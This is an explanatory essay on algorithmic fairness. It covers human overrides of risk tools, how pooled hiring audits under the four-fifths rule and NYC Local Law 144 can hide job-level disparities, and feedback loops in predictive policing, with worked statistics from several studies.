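The clearest difference between Kentucky's court tool and Allegheny County's child protection tool is what it took to override them. Kentucky's judges could set aside a recommendation to release someone and often did. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's agreement to dismiss a high-risk referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without such a default may affect disparities differently. But the Colorado teams had no default, and the missing notices in Allegheny suggest that a default is not always what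 changes people's behavior.

A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public blame, while few people learn when a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. This gives judges more reason to override a model to detain a defendant than to release one. If they are quicker to imagine Black defendants committing violent crimes, they will also override more often to detain Black defendants. Albright's result fits this account, since a recommendation to be lenient gives a judge some protection from blame.

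Whether overrides help also depends on whether the person has information that the model does not use. Screeners in Allegheny County and Colorado heard or read an account of the current incident, and Colorado's score did not use that account at all. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Random overrides shrink a gap in recommendations only if they are equally common in every group, and they can create a gap if judges override more often for one group, as in Kentucky.

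An average can also hide large differences between decision-makers in the same court. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites interviews and observations showing that court staff have mixed opinions of risk scores and that some use them in hearings much more than others. If a tool strongly influences some judges and not others, its effect on a disparity depends on which judges see which defendants, so the same tool could reduce the disparity in one court and increase it in another.

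### Comparing with the past and comparing between groups

Rittenhouse and colleagues mainly compare the county with its own past, and by that standard the tool did well. The comparison between groups is less favourable, because after the launch screeners still sent referrals involving Black children for investigation about 7.6 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in risk, so the researchers also compared families with the same potential for future maltreatment, again measured by removals. Because the county does not assign referrals to screeners at random, they could only calculate a range for this second gap, which was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the launch and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards.

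A county deciding whether to keep the tool needs to compare the current gap with the past one, because without the tool it would presumably go back to something like the old process. A Black family asking whether the county treats them the same as a white family needs to compare how the two groups are treated now, because a smaller gap than before doesn't mean equal treatment.

Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in the racial gap in sentencing when Virginia introduced its risk score, so the score would pass a test based only on whether it widened the gap. But after its introduction, Black defendants still received sentences 12% to 27% longer than other defendants with the same score.

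The gap between two groups can also disappear after an agency adopts a model, even though applicants in both groups become less likely to get help. For example, an agency might approve extra help for 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B before adopting a model, and for 35% in each group afterward.

The old process also determines how easily a tool can improve on the past. If staff were treating two groups very differently, almost any tool that makes their decisions more consistent will narrow the gap, even a tool with considerable bias of its own. In an office where staff already treated the groups alike, the same tool could create a gap.

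## How pooled audits hide disparities in particular jobs

A company that sells hiring software can test it on all its clients' applicants at once or on one job at a time, and the results can contradict each other. Suppose two jobs each receive 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
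| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

An auditor who pools the jobs finds perfect demographic parity. But someone in group B who wants job 1 is half as likely to get it as someone in group A, and better odds in a job they don't want don't make up for that.

Pooling can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any individual job. Suppose job 1 selects 80% of every group and job 2 selects 20% of every group. If group A sends 150 applications to job 1 and 50 to job 2, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. A group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in each job, weighted by where its members apply, so it mixes the tool's behavior with the applicants' choices.

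### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear how to treat hiring tests that unintentionally screened out more members of one group. In 1978 the responsible federal agencies issued joint guidelines. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a test with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

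The 80% threshold is not based on theory. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to 1972 guidance from California and cite an account of the drafting that describes 80% as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. A simple ratio also suited officials who could not be expected to run statistical tests.

Because the ratio ignores sample size, analysts usually combine it with a significance test. If two groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂, and p̂ is the share selected in both groups together, then

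impact ratio = s₁ / s₂

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where group 2 has the highest selection rate. A z below −1.96 or above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with ten applicants of each sex and the other with 100. The last row below adds a larger firm.

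| Applicants of each sex | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 |

All three firms fall below the four-fifths threshold, but only the largest has a statistically significant difference. At the smallest, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. With enough applicants, even trivial differences become significant, so it makes sense to look at both the ratio and the significance test.

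The résumé example showed that the same percentage-point gap produces a lower ratio when an employer selects fewer people. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants therefore falls below the threshold, while a firm hiring 90% and 73% does not.

The Supreme Court has called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb, and it is not a legal definition of discrimination. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well. A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 can help with the first step, though courts have found it unpersuasive in small samples, and an employer can still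 be liable when the ratio is above 0.8. A 2025 executive order has also put disparate impact liability in general under scrutiny.

Software vendors nevertheless often treat the rule as a target. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers commonly test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. A vendor can do this in good faith or mainly to deprive plaintiffs of the statistics they would need to bring a case.

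### Four million applications

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

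Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's database. The models therefore predicted resemblance to current employees, a proxy label for job performance. They recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, this was 58.2% of a position's applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

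The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
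| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The pooled ratios pass comfortably, but about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. The last two rows are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications.

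The corrected rows allow for the number of tests. At the 5% level, a test wrongly finds a difference in about one fair position in 20, so hundreds of tests can produce dozens of false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the results from least to most likely to be due to chance and applies stricter limits to those at the top. With 772 tests, the limit is 5% divided by 772 for the strongest result, twice that for the second strongest, and so on. This is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants. The correction doesn't remove the error that comes from always using the group with the highest rate as the comparison group. In a position with few applicants, that group may have the highest rate partly by luck, which makes every other group look worse than it should.

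Bommasani and colleagues also calculated that if the models had recommended each group at the same rate as the most selected one in the flagged positions, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. Dividing by the number of applications each group sent to those positions gives average gaps of 29 and 25 percentage points, respectively, so the failures of the four-fifths rule were substantial.

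For Black applicants, the missing recommendations amount to 7.4% of all their applications. This is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants, so something else must have offset part of the shortfall. Black applicants may have done better than others in some positions, or applied more often to positions with higher recommendation rates. Either would hide some of the disparity in the flagged positions when the figures are pooled.

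Flagged positions were also large, averaging about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most 170 for the other tested positions. This is partly because differences are easier to detect with more applicants, so the tests may have missed similar gaps in smaller positions.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation to fall below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Those figures are based on ten positions or fewer.

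Combining race with sex revealed more adverse impact. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35%. Both figures exceed the 25.9% for all Black applicants partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate.

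### Why earlier checks of pymetrics found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics earlier compared selection rates across all the company's applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The newer study reproduces that result, then splits the data by position. Because the guidelines assess each job separately, Bommasani and colleagues consider the pooled test at best an incomplete use of them.

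In a 2021 audit that pymetrics funded and some of its staff co-wrote, outside researchers examined seven models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. This finding can be right even if a model has an adverse impact in a particular job, because the constraint applies to the people in the vendor's test data, and those who later apply for that job may differ from them, as they did in Amsterdam. Raghavan and Kim point out that even a test set with the right racial mix can mislead if it differs from the real applicants in other ways, such as education or work history.

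About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race or test positions where too few people did. They are right about the number of people, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race did unusually well or badly. The applicants also came from many countries, with London the most common city, so US guidelines would not apply to all of the positions.

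More importantly, the records end with the recommendation, so they don't show whom employers interviewed or hired, or how well anyone would have done the job. Managers' decisions, like those of judges and hotline screeners, could have made the final disparity smaller or larger. But positions averaged 2,404 applications each, so a human probably never read most of the applications that weren't recommended. The study establishes a large output disparity in particular positions and makes an outcome disparity likely, but it can't show the size of the outcome disparity. It also can't show that any employer broke the law, since an employer might have been able to justify its model.

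### Rejection by every employer

Audits that test each position separately still examine only one employer at a time. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's tool recommends 600 of them. If the tools make independent decisions, a person's chance of ten rejections is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model, the same 400 people are rejected by all ten, but each employer's audit would look the same as if the decisions were independent.

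Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant is rejected from every position they applied to. Their baseline is the rate expected if each position's rejection rate stayed the same but decisions were independent across positions. For someone who applied to positions with rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%.

Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline at every number of applications. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have received none. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. That is only about 21 people, so this result is much less reliable than the one for four applications.

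The researchers found 42 models that at least two employers shared, though few people applied to more than one of the employers sharing a model. More often, employers used different models but the same game results, because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days. One bad result could therefore affect every application a person made for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independence baseline. The team takes this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralized screening.

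This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and face a 63.6% chance. The average rejection rate is again 41.8%. Even if every employer decides independently, 8% of people who apply to four positions are rejected by all of them, close to the 10% in the pymetrics data. Some of the excess could therefore come from employers agreeing about who is suitable. The study has no measure of applicants' quality that would separate such agreement from the effect of sharing a vendor.

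The researchers reran the models to see what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They obtained results from 495 models for 939 applicants from a random sample. None of these applicants was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

Because people don't apply to 495 jobs, the team also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they found everyone who had been assessed by at least one of the same models, then drew at random from all the models that had assessed those people. Applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An application that a model recommends still has to go through a recruiter.

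### Does it matter if employers share a model?

Philosophers and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm throughout a field an algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it excludes more people from work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not employers share a ranking. When they do share one, the first employer hires its favourite and the runner-up becomes the next employer's top candidate. Using different algorithms seems to help more people only if one assumes that each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, which means assuming that variety creates more jobs.

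They make a similar argument about groups. A single biased algorithm could put every member of a group at the bottom, but 90 different algorithms are less likely to all do so. Even so, someone whom every employer ranks second may never get an offer if each employer has a different first choice. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, each group is equally likely to be shut out whether employers share one algorithm or use different ones. Using different algorithms is safer if every available one is known to have an extreme bias against some group, and sharing one is safer if none does. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because it is all in one place.

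A remaining worry is that the same people will be rejected every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that many algorithms together might reject the same people just as consistently. They find more force in the objection that employers using different algorithms can collectively pick better candidates, because each algorithm detects something different.

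Hedden and Raghavan's argument about the number of jobs is convincing, so systemic rejection in the pymetrics data does not show that shared screening increases unemployment. But they mostly consider employers who rank everyone and fill every job, while pymetrics applied a fixed cutoff to a single set of game results that applicants could not improve for 330 days. An applicant screened out this way has to apply many more times to reach a person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this contact can have some value, such as interview practice, but they think the value is usually small for someone who doesn't get the job. To find out whether shared screening changes who is out of work and for how long, researchers would need to link recommendations to hires across employers.

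### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires audits of hiring tools, and its rules allow auditors to pool data. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

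The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead reports the share of each group above the median score. That share may have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could still choose 15% of one group and 5% of another. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can satisfy it.

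The city's rules let a vendor give an auditor data combined from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to merge all positions and employers into one table. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Under these rules, pymetrics could have reported only the passing ratios in the first rows of the table above.

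For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 62% of the audits, they could not tell which jobs the tool screened for. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results, which could happen if the auditor had pooled the employers' data. The law also permits test data when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores.

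In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and none of these ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Missing data make even ratios of 0.8 or higher uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of the most selected group, and another 100 applicants did not report their race. If all 100 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of those 100 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.45 to 1.36. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

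Researchers at Cornell University found published audits from only 18 of 391 companies, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports a similar rate, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. These numbers do not show how many employers broke New York City's AI hiring law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so an employer can avoid the audit by giving that role to a manager. Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance, because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

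The published audits are probably not typical. An audit with bad results could help someone sue, and researchers cited by Consumer Reports suggest that lawyers may see breaking the city's law as the smaller risk. The fine for a first violation is $500. In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about the tools whose audits employers did not publish.

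Enforcement has been weak. In June 2025 the head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the city council that her agency had received few complaints about the law, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Complaints are a poor way to detect this problem because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot calculate an impact ratio.

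DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts these audits. By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they could still miss disparities in individual jobs as long as the rules allow pooling.

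### Choosing a flattering test

Pooling is one of many choices that can improve a reported result without changing the model. Raghavan and Kim describe others. A firm worried about its ratio for one group can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data, or use a dataset so small that no difference is likely to be statistically significant. If a tool searches a platform for the ten best candidates, the firm can choose whom to compare them with, such as everyone on the platform, people in the same industry or only people with suitable qualifications.

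A developer can get a misleading result without meaning to deceive anyone, by testing many models and keeping the one with the smallest measured gap. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates, and each test has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the ten measured gaps will be about 4 points on average, although that model's true gap is also 10 points.

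Black and colleagues demonstrated the problem using mortgage data from Boston. They trained four common types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The right-hand column below shows the split on which logistic regression, a standard statistical model, did best.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
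|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, with about twice the gap of the other models, but it was the fairest on one split of the data. A lender could truthfully report only that split and give the wrong impression. In a smaller set of German credit data, the least fair model had an average gap of 9.2 points, but a gap of only 0.8 points on its best split.

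The choice of place can have a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models in one part of Boston and then applied them in another, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. In a similar test on census income data, the model with the smallest gap at first, 3.3 points, had a gap of 11.5 points after the shift and ranked third out of four.

Searching for a less discriminatory model is still worthwhile, and the search among COMPAS-style models described earlier shows how much it can achieve. But the data used to choose a model can't provide a reliable estimate of that model's gap. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, so that readers can see whether a good result came from the only analysis or was the best of many.

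## How decisions distort the data that the next model learns from

Developers often retrain a model on recent records that its earlier decisions have affected. For example, a police department that follows a model's patrol map records more crime on the streets marked for patrol. Researchers call this a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data or the people it later judges.

The remedy depends on whether decisions have changed the data or the people. Suppose residents of two areas use drugs equally often, but police record twice as many drug offences in one area because they send twice as many officers there. Only the record is wrong, so better data would correct the next model. Suppose instead that a judge jails a man, who loses his job and later steals. The record of the theft is accurate, and better data would only confirm that he has become a higher risk.

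### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on repeated decisions and sorts the feedback loops in them by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged | Students stop applying to a college that admits few people from their group | Some groups are missing from the data |
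| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Past treatment creates real differences between groups |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | A credit score rises after a borrower repays a loan | The records describe some groups less accurately |
| Outcome | The event the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | The records describe some groups less accurately |
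| Machine learning model | Which cases the developer can train on | Police record crime only where they patrol | Some groups are missing from the data |

Predictive policing and lending in which lenders see repayment only from approved applicants both belong in the last row. This loop repeats the selective labels problem with every retraining, and it can distort the recorded data even if nobody's behavior changes. Several loops can operate at once, and Pagan and colleagues note that lending decisions can set off all five.

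A feedback loop can sometimes reduce a bias. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a video website's model initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of recommendations produced new clicks to learn from, and the error shrank to about zero. In another simulation, the model could learn only from users who had been shown the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group. They took much longer to improve for the other group, whose members rarely saw the video, so an audit in the early rounds would have found a gap that later closed.

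### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent it with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. A police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day has three steps:

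1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the area with that color.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The department returns the ball to the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, it also adds a new ball of the same color.

Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Their model simplifies the problem by assuming that officers are equally likely to overlook crime in either area. The only flaw in the data is that the department learns nothing about the area the officer didn't visit.

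If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols. Instead, the share going to area A settles at a random value x, and the probability of each value is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each color, any final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share will probably settle between 59% and 65%, close to the 62% it started from. More data doesn't help, because the department collects it in the proportions it already believes in.

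If the crime rates differ, the starting data eventually stop mattering, but the result is worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher rate eventually gets 100% of the patrols. Suppose the rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, so that area B should get 52.4% of patrols (11/21). If the urn starts with equal numbers of each color, 1,000 patrols will find about 50 crimes in area A and 55 in area B, so 52.4% of the new balls are black. That matches the share area B should get, but once 52.4% of all the balls are black, area B gets more patrols and 54.8% of the new balls are black. The odds that a new ball is black are always 1.1 times the odds in the urn, so area B's share keeps rising.

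The proof does not cover how long this takes. On average, each time the number of red balls doubles, the number of black balls grows 2.14-fold (2 to the power of 1.1). If there are 100 of each at the start, the red balls must double ten times for area B's share to rise from a half to two-thirds. With one patrol a day, that takes nearly 8,000 years. The loop runs faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the software discards old records, as real systems do.

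### What residents' reports change

Real departments also record crimes that residents report, and those reports don't depend on where officers are. In an extended version of the model, reports have a weight of w_r and officers' discoveries have a weight of w_d, which add up to 1. Let d be the rate at which a visiting officer discovers crime in an area and r the rate at which residents report it. If a share x of patrols goes to area A, the expected daily additions to the record are

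Area A: x × w_d × d_A + w_r × r_A

Area B: (1 − x) × w_d × d_B + w_r × r_B

The share of patrols stops changing when area A's part of the additions equals x. Solving for that point gives

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ = r_A / (r_A + r_B) is the correct share for area A, and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)] compares the weight of the reports with the weighted difference in discoveries.

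Suppose officers' discoveries and residents' reports both match the true crime rates of 10% and 11%. With equal weights, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and x = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464. If reports have a weight of only 5%, κ falls to 0.0105/0.0095 = 1.105, and x = 1.053 − √(1.108 − 0.526) = 0.290.

| Weight of residents' reports | Area A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% (correct share) | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
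| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

So a moderate number of reports prevents most of the damage when crime rates are this close. The danger is greater for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug use, because nearly all the records come from officers. The calculation also assumes that people in both areas are equally willing to call the police. If they aren't, the reports are biased too, and giving them more weight moves patrols towards the wrong split between the areas.

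### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls differ in color. A discovery in area A therefore enters the record with a probability equal to area B's share of the balls, and vice versa.

This works because it cancels the effect of the patrols. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is x × d_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × d_B × x. Both contain x × (1 − x), so their ratio is d_A to d_B, however the patrols are divided. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and both crime rates are 10%, officers find 90 crimes in area A and 10 in area B. The department keeps 10% of the 90 and 90% of the 10, which leaves nine from each area.

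An alternative is to keep every discovery but weight it less the more often officers visit the area, much like reweighting the few approved applicants with short credit histories. When the record also includes residents' reports, only the discoveries need thinning, because patrols don't affect the reports. Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit.

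They tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles and other US cities. They ran 300 year-long simulations in which the software trained on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the right share. The corrected predictions were still noisy, but they varied around the right share. A department could use this method without access to the software's code, because the method changes only the input data.

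The method requires some chance of a patrol in every area. Ensign and colleagues chose each day's area at random in proportion to its predicted crime, but they describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions. An area that is never chosen produces no discoveries to reweight. The correction also fails if officers find crime more easily in one area. If both areas have a true rate of 10% but officers discover only half as much crime in area B, two-thirds of patrols will go to area A even after the correction.

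### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and an unnamed city

For a loop to exist, patrols must affect the records and the records must affect later patrols. The second link is built into PredPol, whose developers published its basic formula. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and calculates the risk of crime in each box at time t as

risk(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over its past crimes, each at a time tᵢ. Every recorded crime raises the predicted risk by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. What remains uncertain is how much patrols change the records, and whether the effect is large enough to matter.

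In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the feedback loop for drug crime in Oakland, California. According to Ensign and colleagues, they combined the city's police records with an artificial population of likely drug users based on public health data. When patrols added newly discovered crimes to the record, PredPol's predictions moved far from the estimated drug use, and officers kept returning to the same neighborhoods.

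The starting data were already badly skewed. Ensign and colleagues, who reused them, compared the area with the most recorded incidents to one chosen at random. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, a ratio of 87 to 1, but the areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Based on those estimates, the busiest area should have received 61% of the patrols shared between the two. In urn simulations where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, its share of patrols approached 100%. If the record also included residents' reports with equal weight, the formula above would give it 66%.

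These simulations show that a loop can arise, but they assume that extra patrols find extra crime. They also focus on drug offences, while PredPol's developers say that place-based systems mostly use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary. In that case the loop would be weaker, as the table of weights suggests.

The best-known field test is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the trial to compare arrests by race. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they are co-founders and directors of PredPol.

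Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time. Either the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The comparison covers 249 days with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

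Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, because arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. But if officers discover more crime because they are in a box, both arrests and recorded crimes rise, so this ratio could stay the same even with strong feedback.

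The trial mostly leaves open whether a feedback loop exists. It compared two ways of directing patrols, and analysts who relied on the same records as the algorithm could have shared any bias in its maps. The department also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so anything officers recorded on an algorithm day was soon available to the analyst. A distortion that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. The 20 boxes also cover less than a fifth of a square mile, so even a large change inside them could be hard to detect in a whole division's arrests. The trial is evidence that switching from analysts to an algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested in the short term. Brantingham and colleagues are less optimistic about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as data.

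A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), compares boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not, using PredPol's maps from an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make the maps. This changed the boxes officers saw, but the software kept producing the old maps in the background. Jabri compared boxes on the old maps before the change, when officers received those maps, with boxes on the old maps afterwards, when they didn't. She adjusted for recent crime in each box and for boxes that also appeared on the new maps.

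| Change per 1,000 boxes per shift | Estimate | Average in predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 |
| The same, including the eight surrounding boxes | −4.8 | 25.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents (significant only at the 10% level) | +0.8 | 1.7 |

Serious crime fell by about 30% in the boxes and did not seem to move to neighboring areas. Jabri had no data on where officers went, but the estimated increase in calls about gunshots suggests that they did visit the boxes. The exact size of that increase is doubtful because it is larger than the average number of calls.

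Jabri found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes and their surroundings, with no comparable fall for Black people (p = 0.019 for the difference). The evidence for this difference was weaker in the boxes alone (p = 0.085). Arrests in traffic incidents seemed to rise for Black people, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. She found no significant racial difference for serious property crimes.

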